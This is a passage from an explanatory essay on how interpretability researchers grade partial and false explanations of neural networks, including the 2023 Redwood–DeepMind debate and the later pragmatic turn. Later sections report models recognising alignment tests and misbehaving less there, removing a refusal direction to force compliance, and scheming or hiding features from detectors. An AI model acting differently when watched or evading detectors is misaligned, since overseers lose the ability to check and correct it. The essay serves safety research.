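3. Run the base input again, but with A set to 5. The output is 5 + 7 = 12.
4. Make the same change in the explanation and compare the results.

The explanation that A holds the first digit plus the second also predicts 12. If A instead holds the first digit plus the third, its value is 5 + 9 = 14, and adding the second and fourth digits of the base input gives a prediction of 20.

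Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the explanation give the same output. The true claim about A gets 100%, even if the researcher doesn't know how the network handles the other two digits. The false claim gets 6.7%, because it predicts the right output only when the second and third digits differ by the same amount in both inputs. Under causal scrubbing with B left connected, the false claim scored 62.5%.

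The two tests also use the explanation differently. In causal scrubbing, the explanation determines which swaps are allowed, but nobody compares its answers with the network's. An example from Redwood Research shows how badly this can go wrong. A model plays a game in which it sees a number and has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that it can't compute. Half the rounds are easy and half are hard:

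| Round | Right guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | +10 | −20 | 0 |

The model's best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. Someone might falsely hypothesize that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. Under this hypothesis, a hard round whose correct answer is 1 is interchangeable with an easy round in which the model guesses 1. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces half of the model's "I don't know" answers in hard rounds with correct guesses, which raises the average to 2.6 points. An interchange test would reject the hypothesis without swapping anything, because under the hypothesis the model should give an answer in hard rounds, and it doesn't.

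Interchange interventions are more lenient than causal scrubbing in one respect, because they can miss errors about which route information takes. They usually act on the ordinary network, where a component sends the same value to everything downstream. Causal scrubbing gives every path through the network its own copy of the input, so it can mix many more inputs in a single run.

Requiring identical outputs is often too harsh, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between the network and the explanation, how often to make each intervention, and how to summarise the results. In one of its examples, a model adds two whole numbers exactly, while the explanation rounds each down to a multiple of 10 before adding. For 17 + 25, the explanation gives 10 + 20 = 30, but the model's answer, 42, rounds down to 40. The explanation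 is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens 45% of the time, so its average error is 4.5.

We could equally say that the explanation is right 55% of the time, or that its worst error is 10. An error of 10 is serious if the numbers are below 100 but trivial if they are in the millions. The framework makes these choices explicit but leaves them to the researcher, who could pick the most flattering combination.

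A grade of 70% could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right for 70% of inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which an explanation is exactly right. It tested whether networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences first compute the relations between corresponding phrases. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread", and the noun phrases "every baker" and "no angry baker" also have a logical relation.

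The researchers took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had judged correctly and swapped activations between every two of these examples, which took a million interventions for each location they tested. They linked two examples if the swaps in both directions had the predicted effect, then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. To exclude groups in which no swap changed the answer, they required at least one swap that should change it.

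For almost all the phrase relations, they found a sizeable group in BERT, a transformer that got 88.5% of the test examples right. The groups were much smaller in an older type of network that got 46% right. An explanation is completely true within its group, which an average can't guarantee.

But even a false explanation is usually right for some inputs. The false claim that A holds the first digit plus the third is exactly right for the 10% of inputs whose second and third digits are the same. That isn't a mistake in the test, since the two sums are equal on those inputs, but a researcher therefore has to describe the group as well as report its size.

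**Combining explanations.** Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that requiring every swap in the group to succeed is too rigid. They ask whether an explanation with 70% accuracy is mostly right or completely misleading. They use different explanations for different inputs and report two numbers. Faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy, and strength is the share of inputs covered by an explanation that describes some of the network's intermediate steps. The explanation "the network computes the answer" is perfectly faithful but has a strength of 0%.

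They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them. Between those layers, no single explanation fitted well. Of the explanations involving a partial sum, the best was that the model adds the first two numbers first, probably because a transformer processing the second number has access to the first but not the third.

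They also trained the model on logic problems with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect faithfulness, single explanations covered at most half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80% faithfulness, every explanation covered all 64 inputs, so combining them no longer helped.

This approach gives credit for an explanation that is right in some cases, as long as the researcher says which cases. But it could also reward gerrymandering, because the search assigns inputs to explanations according to how well the swaps turn out, and it tests each explanation only on swaps within its own group. If we divided the four-digit inputs into 19 groups by the difference between the second and third digits, the false claim about A would be perfectly faithful within each group and cover every input. An explanation should therefore lose credit for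 using more groups, and for dividing the inputs in a way that nobody can describe with a simple rule.

An explanation can also get undeserved credit from the method used to locate its variables inside the network. Pîslar and colleagues used a program that rotates the activations to find the directions that best match a variable. More flexible programs can find a match almost anywhere. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching may be. The study also got over 80% interchange intervention accuracy from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

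If we allow only simple linear matching, we may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way. But the study found that the matching needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. This is a reason to report how complicated the matching is and to compare the result with that of an untrained network.

All the tests so far measure only the final output, so a small error early in the explanation can grow before anyone detects it. A test could instead check one step at a time, giving each component its real inputs and checking whether it computes the next value as the explanation says. Errors in separate steps would then add up rather than compound. If a model averaged the outputs of two identical circuits, an explanation that named only one of them would pass, because each step it describes does happen. The test would give credit to a true but partial explanation,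 though researchers couldn't tell from the result that another circuit existed.

### Performance for a given size

An explanation that recovers 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its connections seems better than one that needs half of them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore grade a method on circuits of many sizes. They define the score of a circuit C as

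f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, ∅ is the network with every component ablated, and m is a difference between two logits, one for the right answer to the real prompt and one for the right answer to an altered prompt. They measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. Two numbers then summarise the curve:

- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
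- The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, the full network's score. Zero is best.

The same circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On the indirect object task, the circuit found by Edge Pruning scored 148.6% with mean ablation, which is better than perfect by the performance ratio but 48.6 points off by the distance. A researcher who wants to know which parts of the model help can use the ratio, but one who wants to explain everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance, needs the distance.

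With curves, researchers don't have to defend one arbitrary cutoff, and a small circuit gets credit for what it achieves. But the summary depends heavily on the scale for size. Consider two invented methods:

| Share of connections | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

P finds a tiny circuit that reproduces most of the model's performance, and Q finds nothing useful at that size. Yet the benchmark's formula gives Q a distance of 0.11 over this range and P a distance of 0.15, so Q scores better. This happens because half of the area belongs to circuits with more than half of the connections, which are too large to count as explanations. If we measured size on a logarithmic scale, P would score much better than Q.

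According to the benchmark's paper, the best achievable value for a real network is hard to know. The benchmark therefore also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task, so that researchers can check which connections a method gets right. Across the benchmark's tasks, the best methods for finding circuits were those that estimate each connection's effect and those that learn which connections to keep. The benchmark can show which method finds better circuits, but it doesn't test claims about what those circuits compute.

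**Random circuits.** A circuit's score means more if we know what a random circuit would score. One test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* checks whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour better than randomly drawn circuits do. Zhang and colleagues similarly compared their additions to the indirect object circuit with random additions, and this comparison supports their choice of heads far better than the larger circuit's score alone.

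But this comparison can undervalue explanations of distributed computation. In the model with ten components that share a signal equally, every set of three recovers 30%, so a researcher who described three of them perfectly would do no better than chance.

A careless explanation can also look excellent when compared with random circuits. Suppose one of 100 components supplies half of a signal and the other 99 share the rest equally. A researcher builds a circuit from the important component and nine others picked at random. It recovers about 55% of the signal, while 90% of random circuits of the same size miss the important component and recover only about 5%. The researcher's circuit compares well almost entirely because of one component, even though the other nine were chosen arbitrarily.

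Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, replaces each omitted component with the constant that harms performance least. Applied to a whole model, it gives the best prediction that ignores the input. On the parenthesis task, that prediction is a constant 26% probability of "balanced", so an empty explanation would score 0% instead of the 87% it gets on Redwood's scale.

For the network that adds four digits, using averages instead of resampling doesn't change the grade of a partial explanation. If we keep A and replace B with its average, the squared error is 16.5. The best constant guess has an error of 33, so the explanation recovers 50%. Resampling instead doubles both errors, so the explanation still recovers 50%.

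Optimal ablation and resampling give different scores when components are redundant. In the model that outputs the larger of two identical values, A and B, the best constant for B is 0, so an explanation that names only A scores 100% under optimal ablation and 50% under resampling. Optimal ablation credits A for being sufficient, but it also lets a researcher claim that B does nothing without lowering the score. With thousands of omitted components, the fitted constants might even make the remaining parts solve the task in a way the full model doesn't use.

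**Proofs.** A researcher can also use an explanation to prove how accurate a model is. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of work. An explanation can make the proof shorter by showing that many inputs are equivalent. For the four-digit network, the savings would look like this:

- With no explanation, we have to check all 10,000 inputs.
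- If we understand only A, we check that its output depends only on the sum of the first two digits, which takes 100 cases. That sum has 19 possible values, and we run the rest of the network on each of them with all 100 pairs of last digits. The total is 2,000 checks.
- If we also understand B, we check 100 cases for each node and then 19 × 19 combinations of their values, or 561 checks in total.

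Here a partial explanation gets partial credit, but a false one gets none. If someone claimed that A holds the first digit plus the third, the first step of the proof would fail. A wrong explanation might still lead to a valid proof of a weaker result, such as that the model is at least 40% accurate, but it can't lead to a proof of anything false.

Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it could guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

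Proofs are in one way even stricter than causal scrubbing. Noise that averages out in a scrubbed model can still ruin a proof, because the proof has to allow for the worst case at each step. Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of small, unstructured errors as a central obstacle. A mostly right explanation could therefore produce a guarantee close to zero. A loose guarantee also doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is poor, since a better proof might exist.

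### Keeping the unexplained part visible

An explanation could also explicitly include the part we can't explain. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, do this for a single response to a single prompt. Each graph uses features from a cross-layer transcoder to describe what the MLP layers compute. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP layer's output, the researchers add an error node that supplies the difference. The graph then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and the error nodes show where the explanation has gaps.

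Two scores measure how much influence passes through the error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the words of the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, averaged across nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the answer more.

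Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from error nodes. That feature in turn gets 60% of its input from the words of the prompt and 40% from error nodes. The scores would be:

replacement = 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 71%

The weights in the second formula are 1 for the answer and 0.8 for the feature. The replacement score falls quickly as a chain of reasoning gets longer, like the joint scores in the induction experiment. The completeness score gives credit for each step that the graph explains, even if an earlier step remains unexplained.

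The error nodes made up for large errors. When the researchers replaced a small language model's MLP layers with their largest transcoder and made no corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. Goodfire's later replication had a similar problem. The original graphs also took the attention patterns from the real model without explaining them. Anthropic later extended the method to show which pairs of features make a head attend from one position to another, so the graph includes some of that missing computation.

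Unlike leaving a component connected in causal scrubbing, this approach measures how much the explanation leaves out. A researcher with a 48% replacement score can't present the graph as a full explanation. But both scores measure only how much influence passes through features, so neither would change if a researcher mislabelled a chess feature as "French text".

A graph with small error nodes and high scores could still be wrong about how the model works if its transcoder replaced several steps with one-step shortcuts, as happened in the toy model of logical operations. Anthropic's researchers therefore also changed features inside the real model and checked whether the effects matched the graph's predictions. This test is closer to an interchange intervention.

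### Telling a partial explanation from a false one

Suppose one researcher says that node A holds the sum of the first two digits, and another says that it holds the first digit plus the third. Neither knows what B does. The tests would grade them as follows:

| Test | First plus second (true) | First plus third (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing with B left connected | 100% | 62.5% |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 100% | 6.7% |
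| Share of inputs on which the claim holds exactly | 100% | 10% |
| Performance with B set to its average | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the output that doesn't come from an error node | 50% | 50% |
| Checks needed for a complete proof | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The tests that give both researchers 50% measure how much of the network their explanations cover. Both get the same score because they point to the same node, and these tests don't check what they say about it. The first three tests clearly distinguish the two claims but give the true one 100%, even though it is incomplete. Only the proof reflects both coverage and truth in one number, and that number is easy to interpret here only because the network is so small.

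Interchange interventions separate the two claims most sharply in this example, but unlike causal scrubbing, they require the researcher to predict the output after a swap, which means knowing how the component combines with the rest of the network. In the model that outputs the larger of A and B, suppose a researcher correctly says that A holds the input but doesn't know about B. When a swap changes A from 1 to 0, the researcher expects the output to become 0, but B keeps it at 1. The true claim about A gets 75%, or only 50% if we count just the swaps that should change the answer. Causal scrubbing with B left connected gives it 100%, because it only swaps values of A that mean the same thing.

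A researcher could therefore get much of the missing information by running causal scrubbing twice, once with the unexplained parts left connected and once with them scrambled. The true claim about A would score 100% and then 50%, which shows that it is right but covers only half of the network's performance. The false claim would score 62.5% and then 25%. Its score falls by less than the true claim's between the two runs because the two errors partly cancel. When the third digit is high, the value swapped in at A tends to be too high and the one at B too low.

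In Redwood's induction experiment, for example, leaving four first-layer heads intact raised the score from 76% to 91%, so about 15 of the 91 points came from behaviour that the hypothesis preserved but did not explain.

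## How much of a model's performance must an explanation account for to be useful?

Running a test twice can show how much an explanation leaves out, but not how much it can leave out and still be useful. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued about this with Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in a debate published in December 2023. Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large language model should account for about 99% of its performance, while Nanda thought much less could be enough. The percentages in the debate were rough estimates, and Greenblatt said his 99% came from "napkin math".

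### The case for 99%

Like Chan, Shlegeris pointed out that much of a language model's performance is easy to get. In performance, GPT-2 small is already most of the way from mean ablation to GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore get a high score without covering anything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 small can't.

To show how high the score would have to be, Greenblatt estimated that a version of GPT-4 that kept less than 98% of its performance would be about as good as GPT-3.5, the previous generation. On this scale, 0% is the performance of a predictor that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. Greenblatt added that the numbers needed double-checking.

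A generation of progress can account for only two percentage points of a model's improvement over the frequency predictor. Suppose the predictor has a loss of 5, the older model 2.06 and the newer model 2. The older model then achieves (5 − 2.06) ÷ (5 − 2), or 98%, of the newer model's improvement over the predictor. An explanation that recovers 90% of that improvement has a loss of 2.3, much worse than the older model's. One that recovers 99% has a loss of 2.03, which keeps half of the newer model's advantage over the older one.

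The argument also depends on which abilities are dangerous. If only the newest models have the worrying abilities, an explanation that covers 90% of performance may cover only harmless abilities. Greenblatt thought this mattered most for two ambitious goals: checking whether a model is scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and supervising models whose actions people can no longer understand.

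Greenblatt had a similar concern about explanations of single components. A model can have many neurons that respond to French text, and they can't all have the same function. Each probably does something more specific, so the difference between its real activation and the one that the explanation "detects French" predicts may contain much of what makes the neuron useful. Nanda agreed that these neurons probably do more than detect French.

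Greenblatt acknowledged that an explanation scoring 90% might include some of the new abilities, but said that we couldn't tell from the score whether it did.

### Where the missing performance lies

Nanda found the comparison between model generations compelling, but doubted that GPT-4 was simply 1% better at everything. Much of the difference that matters for safety probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. Nanda cited research suggesting that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in predicting more tokens almost perfectly, though that research used models much smaller than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

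In our invented example, the newer model's loss is 0.06 nats lower on average. Suppose the two models do equally well on 980 of every 1,000 predictions, and the newer one's loss is 3 nats lower on the other 20. Two explanations of the newer model could both recover 98% of the loss but differ in how much of its advantage they preserve. One that raises the loss by 0.06 nats on every prediction keeps nearly all of the advantage on those 20, while one that raises it by 3 nats on each of the 20 and nowhere else keeps none.

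We could test an explanation only where two models differ. For example, Nanda suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation covers. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the percentage, and that we would still have to decide how high it should be.

Shlegeris proposed a more practical test, in which researchers take a task that a large model does vastly better than a small one, derive an explanation from the large model, and use it to close 80% of the performance gap. In Greenblatt's hypothetical example, GPT-3.5 solves 20% of a set of programming problems and GPT-4 solves 50%, so closing 80% of the gap would mean raising GPT-3.5 to 44%. Greenblatt would have been impressed by an explanation that raised it to 40%.

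This test answers the objection about easy performance because the small model already achieves the easy part. But nobody in the debate expected the test to be easy. Greenblatt thought it far harder than anything interpretability had achieved, and Shlegeris expected Nanda's students to fail at it. Nanda suspected that answering even multiple-choice questions would depend on factual knowledge spread over many MLP layers. In the comments, Greenblatt added that preserving 80% of a model's accuracy on programming problems is probably much harder than recovering 80% of its loss on web text.

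Nanda also doubted that anyone could reach 99%, because models are probably big stacks of boring heuristics that interact in strange ways. Nanda would be notably less optimistic about the field if usefulness required 99%. If models are like this, we should expect low scores, but that doesn't show that low scores are good enough. A model made of messy heuristics could still be dangerous, and we might be unable to check whether it is.

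### Is the ablation to blame?

Nanda was also unsure what explains the missing performance. If an explanation recovers 50% of a model's performance, the other half might come from a different algorithm that nobody has found, which Nanda agreed would be very bad. But the ablation itself might cause some of the loss, for example by inserting false information, as resampling can, or by upsetting the balance between heads that normally cancel each other out.

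Shlegeris didn't see why anyone would blame the ablation for the damage when the explanation might be wrong in an important way. To dismiss the damage as a side effect, we would already have to believe that the explanation is right about which parts matter.

Shlegeris has the better argument when attention heads cancel each other's effects, because a complete explanation has to include that cancellation. Nanda's point is stronger for mean ablation, which can put the model into states that an explanation of its normal behaviour doesn't have to cover.

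Two proposals from the discussion could help separate these cases. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or fitting a linear function on top of it, so that later layers could adjust to the disturbance. The linear function seems safer, because a retrained model might relearn the missing mechanism and make a poor explanation look good. John Wentworth, a researcher who commented on the debate, suggested filling the directions that a test removes with noise of the usual size. If performance recovered, the model had probably needed activations of a normal size there rather than the information they carried.

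### What an explanation is for

Sam Marks guessed in the comments that most researchers in the field don't count on explaining nearly all of a model's performance, though they sometimes say they do. Greenblatt clarified that the 99% referred to faithfulness, meaning how much of a component's effect on the loss we can explain in human terms. For a practical task, the right figure could be much higher or much lower.

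**Ruling out a hidden mechanism** requires the most complete explanation, since the unexplained part could contain the mechanism. Nanda expected that listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive would require explaining something like 99.9% of its performance. Shlegeris thought there was probably no single threshold, because each additional part we explain makes us somewhat more confident that the model is safe.

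The chance that a partial explanation would reveal scheming depends on how widely the mechanism is spread through the model. One commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that if at least 1% of a model's circuits were involved in scheming, a few hundred randomly chosen circuits would normally include one of them. With 300 circuits, the chance is about 95%. If only 1 circuit in 10,000 were involved, it would be about 3%. Researchers would also have to understand almost any randomly chosen circuit well enough to recognise scheming, but they usually choose circuits that look promising.

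Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation would settle whether a model is scheming. The explanation might be a huge program in which every line makes sense but the parts interact in ways nobody foresees. Greenblatt therefore didn't expect interpretability, even if it went well, to provide evidence that changed the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction in the odds would lower a 20% probability of scheming to about 2.4%.

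Wentworth defended a more modest way of ruling out influences on a result. If a small set of earlier variables almost completely determines the result, we can rule out every other influence, even if we don't know how the model uses those variables. Lucius Bushnaq's example from the same discussion, a network that draws animals, illustrates this. Its first thirty layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw from these numbers alone. Someone who found the fifty numbers would know that nothing else in the request affects the picture, even without understanding how the network draws.

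This gives partial progress a clear value, but it doesn't lower the standard of accuracy. Wentworth thought 99% was a reasonable everyday threshold for saying that a set of variables determines a result, and that some cases might need many more nines. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that circuit research already looks for such small sets, but that a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to reach 99%. Wentworth blamed primitive methods for this, while Shah suspected that the models really are that messy. Shah was still optimistic about interpretability because useful applications might not need 99%.

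**Detecting a mechanism** can require much less explanation, because one clear sign of deception is informative even if most of the model is unexplained. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the debate, imagined asking a model an innocent question and seeing its neurons for murder and deception activate. Greenblatt replied that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, would do this better. Nanda agreed that researchers should try a probe first, but would trust a feature from a sparse autoencoder somewhat more.

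A partial explanation is most valuable here when the training data can't teach a probe the right distinction. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the causal scrubbing write-up, gave the example of a model that lies if any one of several features is active. In the training data, one of these features is active only when another is too. A probe may therefore ignore it, but a researcher who examined the weights would see that it can cause a lie. Garriga-Alonso conceded that one could also fix this particular probe by searching for inputs that fool it.

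Marks considered a similar problem. A model may represent both "this is true" and "people believe this", and the two may agree on every example that people can label. Researchers could look for all the features that fit the labels and accept a statement only if every one of them marks it as true. Or they could discard features that depend on the model's reasoning about people. Marks cited a study of bird photographs in which researchers had only a rough idea of what each attention head responded to. They removed the heads that seemed to respond to misleading cues, such as location, and the resulting classifier worked better on new images.

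Greenblatt thought the bird task might be easy enough that the model could still do it with a large part removed. In the case of truth, however, researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear cutoff. They could not then use a vague explanation to choose between those features.

**Predicting behaviour on new inputs** requires explaining whatever differs between the old inputs and the new ones. The three-step algorithm for the indirect object task, for example, gives no output when both names repeat. For a project on why chat models refuse requests, Greenblatt proposed using the explanation to write requests that look innocent but the model strongly refuses. This would test the explanation much more directly than measuring its average score on familiar prompts.

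To edit a behaviour, a researcher may only need to know where to intervene. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the example of a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Removing this direction makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and a researcher can remove it without knowing how the model decides what is harmful. However, an edit can fail if the model has another copy of the mechanism, and it can have side effects that a fuller explanation would have predicted.

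### What Redwood did next

Redwood Research had already stopped working on interpretability before the debate. In a January 2024 review posted under Redwood's write-up, Shlegeris wrote that causal scrubbing's main contribution was its negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop. Shlegeris was glad they had stopped and wished they had never tried to produce faithful explanations.

The review gives three reasons why few others had adopted the test. It is moderately annoying to implement, researchers in the field care little about checking whether their explanations are faithful, and the test makes explanations look bad. Shlegeris thinks they look bad "because they actually are unimpressive". Earlier, Shlegeris had been less sure how to interpret the numbers.

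Shlegeris didn't think anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, or that anyone would. Measuring faithfulness therefore no longer seemed very important to him. He thought researchers who work with a model's internals should instead show that their techniques help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

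Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on small models. The published explanation of a network that does modular addition held up well when this researcher tested it, and others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles with known answers. Explanations of trained networks can therefore score well, which counts against the idea that the test is impossible to pass. But these are the toy cases that Shlegeris had set aside, and they don't show whether large models have explanations that could pass.

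### The turn to practical tasks

Nanda's views also changed. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, summed up the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That December, Nanda's team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work on practical safety problems instead.

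One reason was that the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Another was that newer models behave in ways that researchers can study directly, such as noticing when they are being tested. Most existing interpretability techniques also work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length.

A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how well they reconstructed a model's activations with few features. The team later concluded that it had learned little this way, because nobody knew what a lower but still nonzero error meant. Shlegeris had already found loss recovered hard to interpret for the same reason.

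The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were more useful for finding things that researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. Nanda made the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given just after the announcement. He said autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses, but simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

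The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

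Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that a very incomplete understanding can be enough. It is good evidence that researchers can use a model's internals without a full explanation, but weaker evidence that partial explanations of mechanisms are useful, because the researchers needed no account of how the model recognises a test. The simpler method was the one that worked. The result also leaves open how much of the misbehaviour the vector failed to uncover, since the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

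There is a stronger case that partial explanations have helped with the design of new models. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. The usual account of these heads scored 35%, but it could still be useful to designers, who presumably needed to know that matching and copying are important but not everything else the heads do.

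### Should usefulness be the test?

Some researchers think practical tasks are the wrong standard. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new approach, argues that interpretability has overhead that the simpler methods it competes with don't have. If researchers keep only the work that outperforms those methods, they will select for successful interventions and stop measuring understanding. The critique also mentions methods that describe activations in words. These descriptions can include thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which description.

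In a 2026 comment on the 2023 debate, a reader raised a related objection with Nanda, that tasks that are easy to measure could draw the whole field towards methods that produce convincing results but miss something important. Nanda replied that the tasks are only meant to show which research ideas let people do something new, and that nobody is training models on them. The reader answered that a community of researchers can also optimise for the wrong thing. Google DeepMind accepts that this can happen, and gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching models that openly write about lying, but misses strategic deception.

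The team still calls full reverse engineering one bet among several, but wants to judge it by its success on tasks as well. Some of these tasks require real understanding. In one, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. An explanation could succeed here while accounting for a small share of the model's performance, as long as it covered the goal.

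In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team gave a personal defence of trying to understand networks fully. Gao compared practical methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, which gives small and sometimes misleading clues, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that future AI systems may be very different from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

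Gao and Shlegeris draw opposite conclusions from low scores. The strictest tests the field can devise currently score every technique at exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for progress, with the field adopting stricter tests as its circuits improve. But a stricter test makes new results look no better than old ones, so researchers have little reason to adopt it unless their colleagues learn to value rigour.

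One reader of Gao's post doubted that the goal could be reached, because AI systems learn much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer, which is hard in practice because models self-repair and some heads oppose each other. The reader saw little difference between ambitious and practical work if researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain.

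Another reader thought a deeper explanation would be more useful than a detector when developers act on what they find. If they use a detector to train a model, they may teach it to hide what the detector looks for. With a deeper explanation, they could correct the cause of the problem. This reader thought ambitious research could produce useful results within about ten years, especially if AI systems did much of the work. Google DeepMind also wants results within about ten years, but especially values work that could help within two to five, in case powerful AI arrives that soon.
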